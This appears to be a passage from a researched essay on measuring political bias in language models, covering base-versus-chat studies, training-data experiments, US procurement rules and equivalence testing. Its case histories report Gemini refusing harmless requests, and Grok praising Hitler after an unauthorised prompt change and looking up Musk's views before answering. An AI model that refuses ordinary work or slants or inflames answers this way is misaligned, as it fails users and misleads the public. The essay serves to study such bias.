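In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (May 2026), Bladon and Bent reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model short stories about a conflict between two countries. In one story, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country, A or B, acted more justifiably, and then which acted less justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. They kept only the 31 of 79 stories for which models usually reversed their answer when the question was reversed.

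They measured the results in log-odds. If p is the probability that the model sides with China, then

log-odds = ln [p / (1 − p)].

Zero means the model is equally likely to pick either country. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, +3 means about 20 to 1, and negative values mean the same odds against China. The scale is useful because it can register a change from 95% to 99%, which is large in odds but looks small in percentage points.

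| Chinese model | Maker | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen went from roughly even odds in its base version to about 18 to 1 in favour of China. (The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the final odds, which are about 21 times the starting odds.) Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's pretraining text as mainly Chinese. If Chinese text were enough to make a model favour China on this test, the base version should have done so.

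The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, therefore moved towards their maker's side. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test, which accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. Neither result is strong, and GLM's base version behaved so oddly that it may not be a true base model. Without GLM, five of the six models moved the expected way, and the first test gives p = 0.22.

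For a Western company, "their maker's side" means only "away from China". The French company Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on favouring France when asked in English and +0.45 when asked in French. The English figure is uncertain, because the model gave A and B a combined probability of only 9%, but it gives little reason to think that Mistral taught its model to side with France.

The evidence for an effect in Qwen is much stronger than the evidence for a general rule about nationality. Qwen even preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so it can't just have been repeating facts about real countries. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but didn't remove it. Its log-odds on the "more justifiably" question fell from 3.09 to 1.37, which is a drop in the odds from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

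However, when Bladon and Bent had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China and its opponents about equally often. It mostly chose whichever country was listed as B, and wrote reasons to match. The probabilities behind those choices still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. So the 18-to-1 figure describes how Qwen chose when it had to answer at once, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

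The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Post-training consists largely of data too, and other models may have written much of it, as Olmo 3 shows. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, or whether anyone intended them.

### Whether both studies can be right

The two studies have no models in common and cover different subjects. A base model could learn a stance on welfare or migration from the millions of arguments about them on web pages. Those pages contain nothing about an invented clash between China and Canada, so a base model may have little basis for favoring either country until post-training gives it a tendency to take sides.

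The studies also measure different things. Suppose a base model's stances on three policies are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, and post-training turns them into +0.5, −0.5 and +1. The two sets of stances correlate perfectly, so a researcher comparing their pattern would attribute the lean to pretraining, while one comparing their size would attribute it mostly to post-training, which added four-fifths of the strength. Olmo 3 seems to be a milder case of this, since its stances point the same way at every stage of training but are weaker in the base model.

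The neutrality that Bladon and Bent found in base models is only approximate. The six base models other than GLM all scored below zero, between −0.73 and −0.15. If the models were independent, all six would fall on the same side of zero by chance about 3% of the time. They aren't quite independent, because companies train on similar web pages, but a small shared lean from those pages is what we would expect if the bias came from pretraining.

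Researchers could test much of this without training anything, by swapping the tests between the two models. They could give the stories about conflicts to the versions of Olmo 3 that the Allen Institute saved at successive stages of training, as Bladon and Bent suggest, and the European policy statements to both versions of Qwen. If Olmo 3's base model were neutral about countries but left-wing about welfare, the subject would explain most of the disagreement. If Qwen's base version had no stance on welfare either, the disagreement would more likely come from the models or from how the researchers asked.

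### Testing a model that doesn't answer questions

Every comparison of this kind is difficult because a base model continues a text instead of answering a question. Mistral's base version gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score describes only a tiny part of what it might have written. The other six base models gave the two letters at least 99%, so their scores are usable. But a model might divide its probability evenly because it has no preference, or because it has recognised a multiple-choice question and is guessing. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out a preference that their test fails to reveal.

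Chat models pose their own measurement problems. GLM began every answer with a line break and Yi often began with a bracket, so the researchers at first measured the wrong place in the answer. Correcting this reversed the result for Yi, which had seemed to move towards China.

Other comparisons mostly agree that post-training moves models to the left, but they have the same weakness. Faulborn and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions from three model families, and found the post-trained versions further left in all three. The base models' scores averaged close to zero, but this may be because left and right answers cancelled out, since the same base model could come out on either side depending on how the question was worded. They also discarded many of the base models' answers for poor quality.

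Neuman and colleagues gave twelve political questionnaires to the base and post-trained versions of one small Llama model, and found the post-trained version 11% more liberal on average. Most of that difference comes from one scale, on which the base model strongly agreed with every hostile statement about women and the post-trained version disagreed with every one, a difference of 95%. Without that scale, the average difference falls to 3%. The base model also got the most liberal score possible on a general ideology scale from the Pew Research Center. A person with both results would be very unusual, so the base model may have been picking the same option each time.

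Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much post-training had affected their politics, and got the same average of 11%. The match is probably a coincidence, because a chatbot has no record of what it was like before post-training.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found almost no difference between a model labelled "Qwen Base" and its instruction-trained counterpart. The study had eight models act out political situations, such as advising a daughter who thinks her school's rules on gender and sport are unfair, and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). "Qwen Base" scored 25.7 and its counterpart 26.1. But "Qwen Base" may already have had some instruction training, because a true base model would struggle to stay in a role through four rounds and then discuss its own performance.

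The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurred. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's supposed base version had already learned from example instructions. Its preferences among countries varied more than twice as much as those of any other base model, and post-training reduced that variation, whereas it increased the variation in the other models. Olmo 3's base model also learned from some example answers. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how texts about animal welfare affect models, describes a growing practice called midtraining, in which developers train a model on a small, carefully chosen collection between pretraining and post-training to instil particular behaviour. If a lean first appears during midtraining, one researcher could attribute it to pretraining and another to post-training, when they disagree only about which stage midtraining belongs to.

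Lerner and Yvon's study avoids some of these problems because it measured perplexity, which doesn't require the model to give answers. It found a similar pattern before and after post-training, which is evidence that pretraining contributes to the pattern.

### Retraining models on chosen text

Retraining experiments can identify possible causes of a political lean. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining some language models on partisan news and social media posts. The models were small even for that time, and their scores on the Political Compass generally moved towards the politics of the new text. Xu and colleagues count this among the studies that can show a causal link, but they note that it provides little evidence about the original pretraining, in which partisan text is mixed with everything else.

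In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version of this experiment, on the same subject as the Qwen result. They continued pretraining copies of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, or a random sample of web pages. Every copy then went through the same kind of post-training in English.

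After extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than those of a version without it almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. The version without extra pretraining answered that China is an autocracy, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China "is a democratic country".

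Text of this kind can therefore make a model more favourable to China's government, and ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily undo it. This is consistent with the finding that Qwen's preference first showed after post-training, since an effect that can happen need not have happened in Qwen. But it does contradict the slogan "the humans, not the data" as a general rule.

The scripted articles in this experiment were unusually concentrated, because they were the last thing the model learned from before post-training. In ordinary pretraining they would be scattered among billions of other pages. Such text is not rare, however. Waight and colleagues found long passages matching state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training dataset, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known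 government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

Their study also shows pretraining and the prompt working together. When they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. They then looked at 37 countries whose languages few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. They attribute this to models relying more on training text in the language of the question. If so, the lean needs both the right training text and the right prompt, like the lean of 10 in the invented example, and a tester who used only English would miss it.

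Post-training can also produce a lean, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat showed with their economics answers. Because pretraining and post-training can each produce a lean, showing that one of them can is poor evidence that it did so in a given chatbot.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

Influence functions are an attempt to trace a model's answers to individual training documents. In principle, a developer could remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed, but it would have to do this billions of times. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. Leaving out some technical adjustments, the influence of document z on answer a is

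influence = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient for the document, which describes how small changes in the model's settings would affect its error on that text, and g(a) is the gradient for the answer. H describes how the model's average error over all its training text curves as the settings change. Roughly, a document scores highly if learning from it changes the settings in a way that makes the answer more likely.

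In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, to find out where the model had learned it. Then they looked at the method's ten highest-ranked sentences for each test question. For one construction, up to 86% of these were the right kind of sentence. For another, 30% were, while an ordinary keyword search found the right kind every time. For facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, at most 35% were the right kind. Many of the others were only loosely related, such as sentences that mentioned Paris but not France.

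Political leans are probably harder to trace than facts. A model may have learned to support a higher minimum wage from a hundred thousand articles that make similar arguments. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so the method assigns each an influence close to zero, even if together they explain the whole lean. Sindlinger and colleagues list this failure to detect group effects among the method's known weaknesses.

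Adding up the scores by type of document helps with this. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions on about 5.7 million of Olmo 3's training documents, in 576 categories, to find where the model had learned to reason about social situations. The scores pointed to literature, writing about social life and customer support threads, among others. To check this, they made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents. Its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

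Someone could use the same procedure to see whether news, academic writing or forum posts contribute most to a model's answers on taxes. The unlearning step is essential, because without it the scores are only estimates. The procedure also requires a model whose training data is public, and very few developers publish theirs.

### An experiment that could settle a case

To settle where one model's lean came from, somebody would have to run the experiment described by the two-by-two table. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its data and training code are public. The developer would need a second version of the pretraining corpus with as many right-leaning documents as left-leaning ones. According to the labels of Ceron and colleagues, replacing 43% of the left-leaning documents with neutral ones would achieve this balance and change less than 2% of all documents. The replacements should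 match the originals in length and style, so that the two corpora differ only in politics.

The developer would then balance the post-training data in the same way and train a model on each of the four combinations. It would have to repeat at least some of the runs with the documents in a different order, because two models can differ by chance even when they are trained on the same text. Each finished model would answer the same questions at normal length, under two or more system prompts, and readers from both parties would judge the answers without knowing which model produced them.

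The pattern of results would show what to do about the lean. These are three of the possibilities:

| Training material | Effects add up | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, original post-training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Original corpus, balanced post-training | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced corpus, original post-training | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced corpus, balanced post-training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

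In the middle column, the developer can remove the lean by changing either stage, and post-training is almost certainly the cheaper one to change. In the last column, changing only one stage would leave the lean unchanged, and a developer who tried each separately might wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

Training two large models from scratch is expensive, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones. A cheaper experiment is to keep the same base model and change only the post-training. This could show whether different post-training removes the lean, but not whether a different pretraining corpus would have prevented it.

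People outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't run even the cheaper version on those companies' main models, because they don't have the training data or the base models. They can only vary the prompt, or fine-tune a model where the company allows it. The companies could help without releasing the data or base models by running a published test of bias on each base model and again after each later stage of training, and reporting all the scores.

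## Whether the developer intended it

People who call a model biased often add that its developer made it that way on purpose, but that claim needs its own evidence. Measurements can show that a model leans left, and retraining experiments might show that the lean came from post-training, but neither shows that anyone intended it. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics using economics answers that passed OpenAI's screening, so a developer could cause a similar shift by accident. A developer can also fail to produce the lean it wants. Gab intended its model Arya to be conservative, but it leaned left in the Washington Post's test.

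### Four companies with the same chatbot

Suppose four companies sell chatbots that favour votes at 16, and all four give exactly the same answers.

| What happened at the company | Kind of intent | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers told the people who rate answers to reward support for votes at 16 | The company aimed at the lean | The rating instructions |
| A test showed that new safety training had caused the lean, and managers released the model anyway because it was safer | The company foresaw the lean and accepted it | The test result and the release decision |
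| Nobody tested the model's politics | Nobody noticed the lean | Hard to show, since it means proving that no test took place |
| Engineers found the lean, retrained the model and removed half of it | The lean remained despite efforts to remove it | Tests from before and after the retraining |

American criminal law has similar categories. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, separates acting purposely from acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently. The first company acted purposely and the second knowingly. The third may have been negligent, if a careful company would have run a test. The fourth, like the second, released a model that it knew had a lean, and differs mainly in how hard it tried to correct it.

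No test of the answers can tell these companies apart, because the answers are identical. In real cases the answers can carry some information about intent, but only as much as this ratio allows:

odds of intent after seeing the answers = odds before × P(answers | intended) / P(answers | not intended).

Suppose an observer is 10% confident that a company intended its model to have a mild left lean. If 80% of companies that wanted such a lean would end up with one, and so would 60% of companies that never thought about it, the lean is 1.33 times as likely when a company wanted it. Finding the lean then raises the observer's confidence only to 13%. These numbers are invented, but the real ratio is probably not large, because a mild left lean is common among models from competing companies.

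### What the federal rule forbids

In the United States, intent has legal weight. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to skew their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from "intentionally encod[ing] partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless those judgments are "prompted by" the user or "readily accessible" to them. Nearly every phrase in this last rule can be read in more than one way.

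Agencies often buy a model through a reseller or as part of a larger product, so the company that signs the contract may know nothing about the developer's aims. A contractors' coalition objects that such firms cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The order's use of "intentionally" means that the first of the four companies breaks the rule and the third does not, but it doesn't settle the other two cases. If knowing about a lean counts as intent, almost any developer that tests its models has broken the rule, because almost every test finds some difference between the two sides. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 knowing that the model had treated a few pairs of requests unequally. A developer that never ran the test would not have broken the rule, which would give developers a reason not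 to test. The narrower reading, on which the developer must have meant the model to make the judgment, avoids this problem and seems better.

A developer could "encode" ideological bias through the choice of training text, the example answers, the rating instructions or the system prompt. The order doesn't list methods.

**"Partisan or ideological judgments".** The order does not define this phrase, but its opening section describes DEI at length. The description includes the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which most people would object to, and also the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both concepts, so a model might have to discuss them to answer a factual question accurately. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has said the order is mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House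 issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

**"Prompted by".** A user who asks for a socialist's case against private schools can have one.

The exception for "readily accessible" judgments is broader than it first looks. Under the order, the budget office must let vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore encode a judgment on purpose, publish it, and comply with the sentence about intent. An openly conservative or progressive model would still be hard to reconcile with the preceding sentence, which requires a neutral and nonpartisan tool. The two sentences are consistent only if "neutral" can mean "open about its judgments", which is a much weaker standard.

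### What agencies can ask for

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget. In December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which omits the words "such as DEI" from the second principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

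Every agency that buys a language model must request four things: the acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. If its planned use calls for more, an agency can also ask about:

- training activities that affect the accuracy of answers
- system prompts, especially instructions for handling incomplete, contradictory or disputed information
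- the kinds of output that filters block
- changes made to comply with another government's rules
- the results and methods of bias tests, with paired political prompts as the example
- changes that a reseller or other intermediary has made to the model.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. Leaving them out does little harm to an investigation of intent, because nobody can read a motive from billions of numbers. A system prompt is easier to interpret, since it is written in English and usually for a purpose. A motive is probably most likely to appear in the instructions to raters and the messages in which managers discussed test results. The list includes neither, but it gives only examples and doesn't stop agencies from asking for them.

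Vought sets no metric or threshold in the memorandum. An agency may receive a paired-prompt score of 90%, but Vought doesn't say whether that is good enough, or how to get from a score to a finding about intent. Agencies are to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a problem they have identified. Tying the penalty to refusal supports the narrow reading of "intentionally", since a vendor that knows about an imperfect score and works on it isn't the target. In practice, it also lets an agency act without proving what the developer originally wanted.

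### How contracts moved away from intent

The Department of Energy turned the principles into a contract clause in its acquisition letter of May 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The clause sets a test of results, requiring that a system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. It also tests intent by forbidding contractors to "intentionally embed partisan framing" in answers to general informational questions.

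All four companies whose chatbot favours votes at 16 could fail the first test, including the one that never noticed. The contractor must test for systematic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and fix at its own expense any material bias the government finds. If the contractor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. The clause doesn't give a number for "material" or "systematic" either. It does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

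A test of results is easier to enforce, but the word "viewpoint" causes a new problem. Some people believe that nuclear power is deadlier than coal. A model that gives the correct death rates disfavours that viewpoint every time, yet the same clause requires the model to be accurate. The department would presumably excuse such an answer, but its definition of neutrality makes no exception for accurate answers.

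The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, changed its proposed requirements for contractors twice in 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft, which Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes, also listed ways a contractor might intentionally embed political judgments, through the selection of training data, fine-tuning, reference documents the model looks up, system prompts or other settings.

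The version that took effect on 19 October drops the ban on embedding such judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that answers factual questions objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Under this standard of conduct, the four companies would again fare differently. The one that tried and only half succeeded would probably pass, while the one that never looked might not. But the government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains that people could interpret this phrase very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the changes reflect how "unworkable" the neutrality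 requirement is, both technically and contractually.

But GSA can't repeal the order, and contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already objected to "ideological 'tuning'" in a memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, and ordered officials to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a further memo, dated 20 October, calls compliance with the order mandatory and gives buyers contract templates to adapt.

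The most prominent clash between the government and an AI company in this period was over military use of AI. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Anthropic sued over the blacklisting that followed, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign news reports. A court can resolve that dispute without deciding whether anyone put a political judgment into Claude's answers. The order also creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government, so a ruling on "intentionally encode" would most likely have to come from a contract dispute.

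### Neutrality on purpose

Taken literally, the rule would apply even to a developer that trains a model to be neutral, because that training is intentional and requires political judgments.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, for example, lists some of the character traits the company rewards in training, written in Claude's voice. Anthropic intends Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, to avoid rhetoric that might unduly change people's political views, and to keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, much as a professional would with the public.

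Reticence about abortion may not seem neutral to someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or to someone who believes that banning it violates a basic right. Both could complain that Anthropic has trained Claude to treat a settled moral question as open. Anthropic also has to decide which issues count as hot-button ones, because it doesn't want Claude to be reticent about slavery, for example.

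One solution is to distinguish a rule about how to treat the two sides from a preference for one of them. Suppose the two parties swapped positions on every issue. A developer that wanted to treat them alike could keep its rules, whereas a developer that wanted to help the Democrats would have to rewrite them. By this test, the trait about not being identifiable as conservative or liberal isn't partisan. But the order also forbids ideological judgments, and the test can't detect those. A developer that wanted to promote free markets would also keep its rules, whichever party favoured free markets. Anthropic's traits do rest on a widely shared value, roughly that people should make up their own minds about politics.

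The exception for disclosure gives Anthropic a simpler defence, since anyone can read the traits it has published. I think the sensible reading is that the rule forbids hidden favouritism and permits an open policy of even-handedness. The order's wording doesn't quite support that reading, because it doesn't distinguish judgments about politics from judgments about how to discuss politics.

### Gemini's images

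In a few cases, a developer has explained what it changed and why. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and on 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong*.

Raghavan gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. That tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted the feature to create inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any particular group.

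Google intended the variety but, by its own account, not the mistakes. Trump's order describes what seems to be the same case without naming Gemini, and says that the model altered historical figures because "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Google's account supports the first half of that explanation better than the second. Google did choose to vary the people in its images, and the order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation". But the order's wording suggests that somebody weighed DEI against accuracy, while Raghavan describes a failure to think of the cases where they conflict. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff a few days later that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was unacceptable, which he could say without admitting that anyone had intended the bias.

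A company accused of bias has a reason to call the worst results accidental. Raghavan doesn't mention in his post whether anyone at Google saw such images before the launch. If testers had seen them and managers had launched anyway, the mistakes would have been foreseen and accepted rather than unnoticed, but the public would have seen the same images.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok provides several cases from a single year, all involving text that Grok read before answering. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied on X that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it.

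In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to monitor Grok around the clock.

The answers themselves were strong evidence that somebody had intervened, because a model is very unlikely to develop a fixation on one country's politics overnight by accident. If such behaviour is 500 times as likely when someone has ordered it as when nobody has, an observer who initially puts the probability of an order at 10% should raise it to about 98%. But the evidence shows only that some person intended the answers. xAI didn't name the employee or give a motive, and it said the change violated its policies. Whether "the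 developer" intended the answers therefore depends on whether a company is responsible for what one employee does against its rules.

The third case, in July, is closer to Gemini's. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. On 12 July, xAI explained that an update had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. Its engineers looked for the cause by removing pieces of the instructions and testing the results. They identified a few lines, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to be engaging and to match the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts. Nobody had instructed Grok to praise Hitler, but the line about political correctness was written deliberately. It is hard to describe that line as free of ideology, even if xAI never meant to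 restore it.

Unusual answers can also suggest an instruction that doesn't exist. That same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt. xAI said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what its maker might have said.

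### Why most cases leave no such record

The Grok cases were traceable because the cause was a few lines of English added on a known date. The behaviour began soon afterwards, and xAI could remove the lines to see whether it stopped. Gemini's case was less clear because Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean training or instructions added to users' requests. But the mistakes were so conspicuous that Google had to explain them. Both companies knew what they had changed and decided to disclose it.

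An ordinary lean has none of these advantages. If a chatbot has leaned slightly left on taxes since its release, there is no date on which the behaviour began, and the cause may be spread over millions of web pages and thousands of ratings. Outsiders usually can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, let alone identify who made a particular decision. The lean is also too mild to force the company to explain it, and a company that does explain has a stake in what people conclude.

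Even someone with every internal document might not find an intention to bias the model. One team may select web pages for their quality, and another may write rating instructions to reduce insults. Together, these choices can give the model a political lean that nobody at the company intended.

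## What would prove or disprove a claim of bias

Claims that a bias is intentional are among the hardest to settle. Most other claims about bias are easier, but one of the most common can never be proved.

| Claim | What could confirm it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This answer is one-sided" | Reading it against a written rule | Reading it against the same rule |
| "On these prompts, the model departs from this reference point by more than this much" | A measurement that is clearly beyond the threshold | A measurement that is clearly inside it |
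| "The model is free of bias" | Nothing | One clear departure from a standard the speaker accepts |
| "Post-training caused the lean" | Retraining that removes the lean by changing only post-training | Retraining in which no change to post-training affects the lean |
| "The company meant it" | Records such as instructions to raters | Very little, since the relevant record may be missing |

People who agree on a rule, such as the Washington Post's rule about which sides' arguments appear, can usually agree on whether an answer is one-sided. But one such answer is weak evidence about the model, because the software draws its words at random. If a model gives a one-sided answer one time in 20 and 100 people ask the question, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will get a one-sided answer that they can screenshot and post.

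The claim about a measured departure specifies every term in the formula d(O(M, P), r) > t, so a test can show that either the critic or the company is wrong.

The claim that a model is free of bias leaves the prompts P and the reference point r unspecified. It has to hold for every prompt anyone could write, in every language, and no test can include them all. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, acknowledge that the possible topics are unlimited, and offer their method only for confirming a suspected bias in a chosen area. The claim is much easier to refute. If a model reliably writes better essays for raising the minimum wage than for lowering it, and the person making the claim agrees that this counts as bias, the claim is false.

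A model can't be free of bias by every standard, because some standards conflict, as the midpoint and public opinion did in the invented example of ten issues. If the claim is only that the model is biased, anyone can confirm it by choosing a suitable standard, and no result can refute it.

Claims about what causes a lean need retraining experiments, because comparing a model before and after post-training shows only when the lean appears. For example, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on American survey questions. The base versions mostly scored near the political centre, and the post-trained versions scored closer to the average strong Democrat.

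### Finding no difference and showing there is none

Finding no statistically significant difference between the help a model gives the left and the right does not by itself show that the model is even-handed, because a small test will miss most differences. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion rested only on a non-significant result.

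No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter, if someone has first decided what size would matter. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheap new drug works as well as an existing one.

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a margin Δ, in one direction or the other. For a model's lean, the tester calculates

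(lean + Δ) / SE and (lean − Δ) / SE,

where SE is the standard error, which measures how much the lean would vary by chance from one sample of prompts to another. If the first number is above 1.645 and the second is below −1.645, the tester can reject a lean of Δ or more in either direction, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the lean lies wholly between −Δ and +Δ.

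Lakens lists four possible results when a tester checks a difference against both zero and a margin. The table gives an invented example of each, with a margin of 3 percentage points. A positive lean means the left got better help more often, and the pairs are assumed to be independent.

| Pairs tested | Left did better | Right did better | Lean | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
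| 1,350 | 40 | 28 | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 | No lean detected, and any lean is within the margin |
| 1,350 | 44 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | A real lean, but within the margin |
| 1,350 | 68 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.1 to 6.0 | A real lean, beyond the margin |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | −2.6 to 6.6 | Undecided |

A non-significant result is weak evidence that a model is fair. In the small test, for example, the model's lean isn't significantly different from zero, but it could easily be twice the margin.

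Halving the margin quadruples the sample a tester needs. If a model treats 5% of pairs unequally and has no true lean, the tester needs about 1,070 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the lean is under 2 points, and about 4,280 to show that it is under 1 point.

The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough to fit almost any result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of models that grade other models, calculates its margins from its own data, so it reports them as bounds on how large an effect could be and doesn't claim equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance for comparing eight similar models, and justified it by the gap of 30 to 48 points between those models and another group.

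For political bias, a better basis for the margin may be the smallest difference that users notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example. When patients with back pain mark its intensity on a 100-millimetre line, they begin to say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. A tester could show people pairs of essays that differ in quality by known amounts, and find out how large the difference must be before they feel that one side got worse help.

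Arbabi and Kerschbaum applied the language of equivalence testing to bias in models, but reversed the usual assumption by starting from the premise that a model is within the margin of a group of comparison models. Their test can therefore show that a model deviates from the group, but not that the model matches it. The test flagged the version of DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's own website for its answers about China, but not the same model hosted by Amazon. On 100 questions about American politics, it flagged no models, which is compatible with all of them being neutral and with all of them leaning the same way.

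Aldahoul and colleagues reported an informative negative result from a randomised experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. In ordinary conversations, where nobody had instructed the model to argue for a side, they detected no effect on the voters' opinions, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had preregistered as meaningful. When they instructed the model to argue for one side, opinions moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to the ordinary conversations.

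### How much data a claim needs

If Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts are independent and 95% of them pass, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,350) = 0.012,

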